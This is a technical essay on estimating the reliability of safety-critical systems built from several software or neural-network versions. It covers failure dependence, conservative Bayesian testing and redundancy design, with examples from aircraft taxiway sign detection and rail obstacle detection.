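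Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence at this level either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the vote, more than 300 times too low. The engineer would have to test the system for as long as a single version with the same target to rule out such rare coincidences.

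Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept more modest targets or stop trying to demonstrate the current ones by experiment. Their argument does not apply to a target of 0.001 or 0.0001 failures per demand, which thousands or tens of thousands of good tests can support.

### More versions mean more unknown probabilities

One version has a single unknown failure probability. For a pair, each demand has four possible results: both versions are right, only A fails, only B fails, or both fail. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three are unknown. With N versions, there are 2ᴺ patterns of right and wrong answers and 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns, or 7 for three versions, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The versions' individual failure probabilities provide only N of these numbers, and an engineer who multiplies them fills in the rest by assuming that the versions fail independently.

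The engineer can avoid estimating all these probabilities by testing the complete system and recording only whether its final output is right. The only unknown is then the system's pfd, so the original formula applies. A pair with a target pfd of 0.0001 needs 46,050 tests without a system failure for 99% confidence, as many as a single version with that target.

Suppose two versions each pass the same 4,603 tests. For each version, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that its pfd is below 0.001. The tests support only the same limit for the pair, because the pair was also tested on just those 4,603 demands. Multiplying the two limits would give one in a million, but that claim needs about 4.6 million tests.

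Diversity can still make a system likely enough to pass that the test is worth attempting, although it does not shorten the test. A 1-out-of-2 pair handles a demand correctly if either version does. If the better version has a pfd of 0.0001 and the pair has one of 0.00001, the version has a 1% chance of completing 46,050 demands without a failure and the pair has a 63% chance.

Back-to-back testing cannot replace checking the answers here, because it misses the failures that both versions share.

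### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The formula leaves out what the engineer knew before the tests. *Bayesian inference* includes that knowledge in a *prior*, a distribution that describes how strongly the engineer believes in each possible pfd before testing. The tests then shift belief towards the pfd values that make the observed results most likely. Unlike classical confidence, the outcome is a probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the test results.

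Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new system. An assessor may have grounds to be 75% sure that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below some value, but not to say how that 75% is distributed below that value. If the assessor picks a distribution for convenience, its shape can determine the answer, particularly when testing has produced no failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one or two statements like the 75% one, and uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the claim.

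In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is no more than 0.00001 and wants to claim that it is no more than 0.0001. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 0.00001, the worst value it allows. It puts the other 25% just above 0.0001, where the claim is false but the tests are least likely to reveal it. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is:

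0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 · (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

After 10,000 tests, this gives 0.679 / (0.679 + 0.092), or 88%. Reaching 95% takes about 20,500 tests, and 99% about 38,850. The classical formula requires 46,050 for 99%, although its confidence has a different meaning.

The number of tests saved depends on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 26,600 tests to reach 99%, while one who starts with 50% needs about 51,100, more than the classical number. Earlier evidence can cut testing substantially only if it is strong. For such evidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use. They also mention failure-free simulation and the verification of simple safety subsystems. A new kind of neural network may have little comparable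 history.

An assessor can start with as much confidence in a 1-out-of-2 pair as in one of its versions, because the pair never misses more than the better version does. To start with more confidence, the assessor needs evidence of how much the versions' failures overlap.

### Doubts about independent tests

Salako and Zhao also examined the case where the assessor is unsure that the tests are independent. Their model has one probability for failure in general and another for failure right after a previous failure. If the second is higher, failures come in bursts.

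If the assessor gives any weight to this possibility, successes raise the conservative confidence at first but can eventually lower it. A very long run without failure is also consistent with a system whose failures come in long bursts that have not yet begun, and the worst-case prior gives this explanation as much weight as the assessor's beliefs allow. Salako and Zhao mention other unfavourable explanations, such as tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against long bursts.

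If the system might have no faults at all, the confidence levels off instead of falling. With θ for the initial confidence that there are no faults, φ for the initial belief in bursts and b for the claimed pfd, the limit is:

θ / [θ + (1 − b) · φ]

If the assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and puts the chance of bursts at 5%, no number of successful tests can raise the confidence above about 93%. To reach 99%, the assessor would first have to reduce the chance of bursts to about 0.7%, for example with evidence that the system resets completely between demands.

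### How much the choice of prior matters

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general method for finding the worst result among all the priors that agree with an assessor's limited beliefs. Each prior is one inference problem in the collection. The claim is about the probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failure.

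For comparison, a *uniform prior* treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. A more cautious assessor might accept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd: below 0.000001, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and above 0.0001. That assessor would need 46,861 demands without failure to make the same claim, about ten times as many.

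The difference comes from where the two priors put belief within the highest range. The uniform prior spreads it evenly up to 1, so most of it is on very unreliable software, which a few tests rule out. The worst-case prior puts it all on a pfd of about 0.00024, which is high enough to weaken the claim but low enough that the software could pass thousands of tests. Across the three claims and three sets of ranges that Salako and Muhammad tried, the worst-case prior required between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands, while the uniform prior required 4,602 in every case.

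A failure during the test increases the amount of testing needed. For the claim about the next 46 demands, one failure raises the total from 4,602 to 9,229 under the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 in the conservative case. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after engineers fix the fault, it is more cautious to count both the successes and the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start again and ignore the earlier tests.

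### Incomplete operating records

Records from real use often show that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study an in-car monitor that must decide whether to intervene. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a basic log may record both only as failures.

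If there are no failures, the calculations all require the same number of successes, whether or not they account for the type of failure. After a single failure, the requirements can differ greatly. In one example, an assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor meets an extremely strict target. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions and one wrong one. If the assessor knows the type of failure, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further successes. A calculation that ignores the type requires only about a thousandth as many.

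Knowing the type of each error makes the assessment stricter because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two types. A cautious assessor must therefore treat a single error of that type as strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The example assumes that neither type can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵. If the assessor sets a minimum only for their combined rate, no number of later successes can restore the confidence lost after such an error. If a log does not record error types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest result.

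If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, engineers cannot observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. They have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in a simulation, and the reconstruction may be wrong. The calculations do not include these errors.

### Estimating a classifier's reliability cell by cell

The methods so far treat a model as a sealed box. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead divide the possible inputs of a classifier into small regions, or cells, and estimate its reliability in each one. The probability that it misclassifies a random input is then:

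λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input from real use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. Suppose there are only three cells, for clear weather, rain and snow, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and error rates of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1. The overall probability of error is 0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.002 = 0.0045. If snow becomes five times as common and clear weather becomes rarer by the same amount, it rises to about 0.012. The engineer can calculate this without new tests, as long as the error rate within each cell stays the same.

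The method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same right answer.
2. Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell, using a smooth curve fitted to data from operation.
3. Run the classifier on random inputs from each cell and count its errors.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and combine their uncertainties into an upper limit for λ.

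Some cells contain no real data, so nobody has supplied the right answer for them. For each of these, Dong and colleagues use the answer that the classifier gives most often in that cell. This assumes that the classifier is mostly right there. If it is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts every error as a success.

In their simplest experiment, the inputs were points in a square, which the researchers divided into 62,500 cells. The method estimated an error probability of 0.0049, but the classifier was wrong on 1.8% (0.018) of ordinary test points. If those points represented real use, as the method assumes of its data, the plain test error was an unbiased estimate of the error probability, and the cell-by-cell estimate was probably too optimistic. The published 97.5% upper limit, also 0.0049, seems too low as well. It is consistent with the published variance only if that variance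 is really a standard deviation. Otherwise, the limit should be about 0.0088.

The method is much harder to use on images, because dividing each of 100 pixels into 250 levels would create about 10²⁴⁰ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test the classifier on small regions around a random sample of images. The resulting limit covers the uncertainty from sampling the regions, but not errors in the estimated profile or in the error rate of each region. An assessor could use such an estimate as part of the earlier evidence for a Bayesian calculation, but using it instead of operational tests would be unsafe.

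For two classifiers, the engineer would have to count the inputs in each cell that both get wrong. Multiplying their error rates within each cell would again assume that they fail independently, which may not hold because some inputs in a cell may be harder than others.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

One kind of pair does allow an engineer to multiply two probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a 1-out-of-2 pair in which channel A is complicated and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault.

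The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(A and B fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

The multiplication is valid because whether channel B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives. A difficult demand can therefore make both channels more likely to fail without making B more likely to contain a fault.

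If A has a pfd of 0.001 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001. To demonstrate these figures with 99% confidence, testing the complete system directly would take about 460,500 tests, while testing A alone takes 4,603. Most of the remaining effort goes into analysing B.

In practice, nobody knows the two numbers exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, point out that the product applies to the actual probabilities, so an assessor has to deal separately with uncertainty about their values. If the assessor is 99% sure of the limit for A and 99% sure of the limit for B, they can be at least 98% sure that both hold and that the system's pfd is at most 0.00001. If the doubts about the two channels have a common cause, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements, both limits may be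 wrong together. Without further evidence, that 1% case could contribute up to 0.01 to the probability of failure on the next demand, which is a thousand times the product.

Proving that a channel has no faults is also hard. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd is tiny but not necessarily zero. If channel B has a pfd of at most one in a million whenever it is quasi-perfect, this adds at most one in a million to the upper limit on the system's pfd.

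A claim of perfection can help a single version too, as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* explains. A version with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 has only a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands over its lifetime without failing, whereas one with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many demands it handles.

The two factors need different evidence. For A, the engineer needs realistic, independent tests of an unchanged model, with reliably checked answers. For B, the evidence can include a very simple design, mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, review of whether the specification is right, and the record of similar components. Failure-free tests can strengthen the case for B, but a reasonable number of them cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a billion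 demands.

An image-recognition network could be channel A but hardly channel B, since such networks almost always get some images wrong. A second network therefore does not give the engineer this shortcut, but a simple conventional channel may. The conventional channel also needs its own sensors and power supply, because even a perfect program does not protect it from a hardware failure that affects both channels.

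## Why first reliability studies assume a single version

Several reliability studies of AI components assume a single trained model, even when the finished system may contain more. Pai's study of the aircraft emergency braking system gives a reason for this assumption and calculates what the network must achieve under it.

### From a flight target to a limit per image

Aviation guidance allows a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, about once per 1,000 flight hours. Over a four-hour flight, the probability is 0.004. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues described the braking system in a 2024 case study, which Pai adapts. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into the component failures that could cause it, and allotted 0.0004 per flight to signs that the network misses. An average flight encounters two No Entry signs, which leaves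 0.0002 for each. Pai states this figure per taxi operation.

Pai also corrects the fault tree, which had treated a missing alert as a breakdown of the alerting system. An alert can be missing while every computer works normally, because the network did not recognise the sign. He therefore adds the network's insufficient performance as a separate possible cause, alongside hardware failures. To isolate this cause, he assumes that the camera works, the images arrive uncorrupted and nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign.

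The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, it covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At about ten images per second, that is enough time for twelve images.

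Since six detections out of twelve confirm a sign, the system misses it when the network misses seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways the network can miss i of the 12 images. The result equals the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

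The permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower the limit to about 0.08, and requiring five would raise it to about 0.17. Requiring only five makes false alarms more likely. If the network wrongly detected a sign in a tenth of empty images, with independent errors, the system would confirm a false sign in about 1 window in 1,850 with six detections and 1 in 230 with five. The 2024 case study used five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. Pai's formula gives a probability of 0.0004 for that combination, twice the target.

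To check the network's miss rate, Pai uses a general statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the engineer needs 26,393 independent test images. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic because the bound holds for any distribution of the data.

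### Successive images of one sign

Pai defends applying this formula to correlated images on two grounds. First, random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. Second, the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must still check on real image sequences.

The first argument doesn't show that a miss rate of 0.1 is strict enough. Suppose the network misses half of the images on 10% of approaches, perhaps those in heavy rain, and about 5.6% of the images on all others. Its average miss rate is 0.1, as Pai requires. But it misses at least seven of twelve images on 39% of those difficult approaches, so the system misses 3.9% of all signs, almost 200 times the target. Even if only 1% of approaches were this difficult and the average stayed at 0.1, the system would still miss signs at about 20 times the target rate.

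The second argument is sounder, because Pai's requirements include the limit of 0.0002 for missing a sign altogether, which is the requirement that protects the aircraft. An engineer can test it directly by counting each approach to a sign as one test, so the correlation between images within an approach no longer matters. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the target with 95% confidence, which is fewer separate scenes than the 26,393 independent images would need.

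Pai's requirement for the network therefore rests on a cautious assumption about the system's design but an optimistic one about the images. He also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

### How a second version changes the target

Pai assumes a single channel because it is the weakest design, with nothing to make up for the failure of any element. The model must therefore meet a stricter target than it would in a design with redundancy or diversity. He considers this the worst case that the system can tolerate, and so an appropriate starting point.

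If a system has a target pfd of 0.0001, a single version must meet that target itself. In a 1-out-of-2 pair with independent failures, each version needs a pfd of only 0.01, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Assuming independence therefore makes the requirement for each version 100 times looser.

Engineers often use the *beta-factor model* for cases in between. It assumes that a fraction β of each version's failures also affect the other version, and that the rest occur independently. For two versions with the same pfd p:

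pfd of the pair = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If the versions share a tenth of their failures and each has a pfd of 0.001, the pair has a pfd of 0.0001 + 0.00000081, just above the target. Each version must therefore have a pfd of about 0.00099 or less. (Machida's β, for one model with two cameras, is a different quantity.)

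| Share of failures in common (β) | Permitted pfd of each version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.0062 |
| 10% | 0.00099 |
| 50% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.0001 |

If just 1% of failures are shared, the permitted pfd falls by more than a third. Above about 10%, the second term hardly matters, and the permitted pfd is roughly the target divided by β. The hardware values that Littlewood cites, 0.07 to 0.4, would allow each version a pfd from about 0.0014 down to 0.00025. Machida's two best digit-reading networks shared about half of the smaller set of errors. With that much overlap, adding a second network would only double the permitted pfd.

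If two detectors were assumed to fail independently, the pair could meet Pai's target of missing a sign with probability 0.0002 even if each detector missed one with probability 0.014. By Pai's formula, the limit per image would then rise from 0.124 to about 0.25, so a network that misses the sign in a quarter of its images would pass.

Misjudging how much two versions' failures overlap can make the pair far less reliable than intended. Suppose a designer assumes independence and accepts two versions with pfds of 0.01 each to meet a target of 0.0001. If the versions actually share a tenth of their failures, the pair has a pfd of about 0.0011, eleven times the target. The sound part of Pai's argument is that a 1-out-of-2 pair meets the target whatever the overlap if one of its versions meets it alone.

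### The reasons that researchers give

Other researchers restrict their studies in similar ways, but not all for Pai's reason. Fenn and colleagues, who include Pai, start with the single channel because it is the simplest architecture, then add monitors and backups. They judge that a single channel rarely suits functions with more than minimal safety requirements. This is compatible with Pai's study because a missing alert on the taxiway counts as a minor failure.

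Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider one network that does not learn in service. They treat it as a single component because it is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations, which they see no need to divide further. This reason concerns the structure of the software and has little bearing on whether a second network would help.

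Their restriction to low-criticality systems matters more. They regard tracing each detailed design element back to a requirement as practically impossible for the weights of a neural network, and the aviation software standard does not require it for these systems. Within these limits, they could argue in their first study that a developer can meet every objective of the existing standard.

Zhao and colleagues model a self-driving car as a finalised vehicle with a constant failure rate. They say they chose this model because it is simple enough to show the difficulties of safety assessment, and because it allows comparison with a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The model restricts how the vehicle changes over time but does not limit its number of channels, and the vehicle may well include a separate safety subsystem. However, they point out that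 retraining the main model also changes which failures that subsystem has to catch. An assessor who allowed the main model to change would therefore have to reassess how well it works with the subsystem.

Dong and colleagues assess one pre-trained classifier at a time. They use a fault tree to turn the system's target into a limit for the classifier, trying different ways to divide the target among components until they find a practical one. Engineers may then have to retrain the classifier several times before it meets that limit. This procedure suits a single model because it produces one probability for each component. Assessing a pair of classifiers would also require the probability that both fail together.

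### Reasons that follow from the order of the work

Other reasons are inferences from what engineers can know at the start of a project. One version has a single unknown failure probability, whereas a pair has three. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which discusses a railway system that must recognise people on the tracks, explains that engineers can estimate causes of failure separately only if the causes are independent. Otherwise, they need a model of how the causes depend on each other, such as a Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states.

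Nobody can measure the dependence between two versions' failures until both versions exist. Testing network A shows which signs it misses, but not which of those a future network B will also miss. Overlaps measured in other projects can suggest a range, but they vary too much to replace a measurement on the actual pair.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) calculates that one obstacle-detection module for a driverless freight train would miss an obstacle with a probability between 0.0016 and 0.005, depending on how often its classifiers err. It then combines three modules, and the train brakes as soon as they disagree, so a dangerous miss requires all three to miss the obstacle. The study assumes that the modules fail independently because they were trained differently and use different image-recognition software, but it does not measure whether they do.

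If the three modules fail independently, the probability that all three miss an obstacle is between about 4 and 130 in a billion. But if just 1% of one module's misses were common to all three, perhaps because fog hid the obstacle from every camera, the probability would be at least 16,000 in a billion, which is hundreds or thousands of times higher. The result for one module is a useful starting point, but most of the improvement claimed for three comes from assuming that they fail independently.

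A single-version result also provides the baseline needed to measure how much a second component helps. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) first calculates the error probabilities of an emergency-braking detector working alone. It then adds a second detector for unfamiliar inputs, which can override the first.

The baseline needs to include the versions' reliability as well as the improvement from voting. Nogueira and colleagues point out that weak programs can make an unreliable system even when they fail fairly independently. Strong programs with highly correlated failures can make a reliable system that gains little from voting. A designer who compared only the improvement from voting might choose the weak programs.

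A designer can also use a single-version result to estimate how different the second version would have to be. Suppose the target pfd is 0.0001 and the first version's is 0.0005. By the beta-factor model, an equally good second version could share at most about 20% of its failures with the first. If the first version's pfd is 0.01, the second could share none. In that case, improving the first version is a better plan than hoping for independence.

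Cost is another reason to begin with one version. *Galapagos* (2024), which proposes using language models to produce program versions automatically, notes that development time and resources grow at least in proportion to the number of versions. If the first version meets the target alone, the designer may avoid this expense, along with the extra computing and maintenance. If it performs very poorly, the project can stop before anyone pays for a second.

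### Where one version is not the worst case

Pai's argument that a single channel gives the strictest target depends on how the later system combines its versions and on which errors matter. The next table shows how reliable each version must be to guarantee system targets of 0.0001 each for misses and false alarms, however much the versions' errors overlap.

| Design | Limit on each version's misses | Limit on each version's false alarms |
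|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Pair, either version can raise the alert | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Pair, both versions must agree | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Majority vote of three | 0.000067 | 0.000067 |

When either of two versions can raise the alert, the single-version target is strict enough for misses but too loose for false alarms, because the pair can raise up to twice as many as one version. The target is also too loose for a majority vote, which can fail up to 1.5 times as often as each of its versions. These are worst cases, and many real combinations will do better, but calling a figure conservative means claiming that it covers the worst case.

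*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a working example of the pair that requires agreement. It adds a second network and a monitor to an earlier airport-sign detector that used one network. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

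This protects against one network reporting the wrong sign. But if one network detects a No Entry sign and the other misses it, the monitor blocks a correct detection. If the braking system treats an invalid output as no sign, it could miss almost twice as many signs as it would with one network. If it instead warns the crew or slows the aircraft, the blocked detection could cause a false alarm. A single network's figure for missed signs therefore does not automatically apply to this two-network design.

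Majority votes can also amplify a shared fault. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates votes among three AI reviewers on unsafe tasks. When a shared fault corrupted the information the reviewers retrieved, two of them each failed on 87.3% of the tasks and the vote failed on 96.7%. Without the fault, the vote failed on 0.7%. These are simulated reviewers rather than a safety system, but the arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's examples of very difficult inputs.

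The software that combines the versions can also fail. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) describes the program that runs an N-version system as complex. It has to give all versions consistent inputs, keep them synchronised, pass messages between them, enforce time limits and run the voting procedure. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) warns that the added complexity of a more elaborate design, with self-checking versions, may introduce new faults.

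Suppose one version has a pfd of 0.0001, and the probability that both it and a second version fail is 0.00001. If the combining software loses a correct alert on 0.0002 of demands, the complete system has a pfd of about 0.00021, roughly twice that of the single version. The second version helps only if the combining software adds fewer failures than the second version removes. This condition is fairly easy to meet with a simple circuit in which either channel can trigger the alarm, but harder with software that matches boxes, waits for slow networks and settles disagreements.

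Two versions may also share equipment after their outputs are combined. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Protection functions that use different sensors or physical principles can still depend on the same final actuator, power source or configuration procedure. On the taxiway, two networks might send their results to the same braking controller and warning display. A second network would not reduce failures in the controller or the display.

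An engineer cannot predict the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 pair by squaring the pfd of a single version. Two versions that each have a pfd of 0.0001 can form a pair with any pfd from 0 to 0.0001, so a single-version study does not show how much, if at all, a second version would reduce the pfd.

Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that naive attempts at a conservative assessment can be too optimistic. Whether an assessment is conservative depends on which quantity the assessor wants to know. A figure that is cautious for missed signs may be optimistic for false alarms, and the same caution applies to Pai's target.

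### From a first study to a multi-version system

The first study is more useful later if the engineer keeps the result for every test input, not just the total number of failures. The engineer also needs to keep the inputs, the correct answers and a record of how often each type of input occurs in use. A second version can then run on the same inputs.

The second version should differ from the first in ways that might remove shared failures. Morikawa and Matsubara call for different models, training data and kinds of input, and for separate development teams. They also say each model should run on sufficiently independent equipment, detect its own faults and stop its output before that output can interfere with the other models.

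Dmitriev and colleagues, for example, used two object-detection networks. The first, YOLOv2, looks for objects in a single pass, and they had trained it on images from one flight simulator. The second, Faster R-CNN, first proposes areas where an object might be and then classifies them. They trained it on images from a different simulator. Different people built the two networks with different programming languages and training software, and the requirements also called for different hardware.

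But both sets of training images followed the same written requirements, which specified three airports, four types of weather and a distance of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. If those requirements leave out an important situation, both networks may handle it badly.

The engineer then has to record what both versions do on each input. Here is an invented result from 10,000 approaches to a sign, with each approach counted as one test:

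| | B detects the sign | B misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A detects the sign | 9,958 | 22 |
| A misses the sign | 12 | 8 |

In 10,000 approaches, version A misses 20 signs and version B misses 30. From these totals alone, the number of signs that both miss could be anything from 0 to 20. In the full record, both miss 8, so the pair's estimated pfd is 0.0008. If the versions failed independently, the expected number of shared misses would be only 0.06. Adding B reduces A's misses by 60%, which is a substantial reduction but far smaller than it would be if failures were independent.

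With 8 joint misses in 10,000 approaches, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that the pair's pfd is below about 0.0014. If there had been none, the limit would be about 0.0003. As in Butler and Finelli's example, even zero joint misses would not show that the failures are independent.

Pai suggests extending his study's analysis to false alarms with a *multinomial model*, which handles tests with more than two possible results. The same model suits a pair of versions, since each approach falls into one of the four cells in the table. To count false alarms, the engineer needs a similar table for scenes without a sign.

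A measure of disagreement cannot replace this record. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how much the boxes from their two networks overlapped. They set the monitor to require an overlap of at least 0.32, measured as intersection over union, so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. The average overlap was 0.66. (The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, since no set of values between 0 and 1 can have one above 0.5. The curve that they fitted implies about 0.15.)

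These figures help to choose the monitor's setting, but they do not measure how often both networks miss a sign or give it the same wrong label. In both cases the networks agree, so the monitor has nothing to detect. The number of test images matters too. The published example of their data records covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow. If the two networks never failed together on 48 independent snow images, the engineer could say with 95% confidence only that they fail together on fewer than about 6% of such images.

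The joint record matters because their safety argument relies on the two networks being different. With two networks and a monitor, they assign each network to level D, although the complete system must meet the stricter level C. They analysed 23 objectives of the aviation standards that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network models instead of the final program. They justified the other 5, which include tracing the design to its requirements and measuring test coverage, by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. That justification is weaker if both networks fail on the same signs.

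Finally, the engineer has to test the combined system on new inputs, because any already used to choose the second version or set the monitor no longer provide a fair test. The new tests should run from the cameras to the alert or the brakes and include the combining software, delays and false alarms. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* shows why delays matter. In its combined system, a dangerous failure can occur when the main detector either misses an obstacle or does not finish in time, and the second detector then fails to override it.

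*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that a successful test of one part does not show that the complete protection function will work when needed. For the taxiing aircraft, a test passes only if the crew receives the alert, or the aircraft brakes, in time to stop before the sign.
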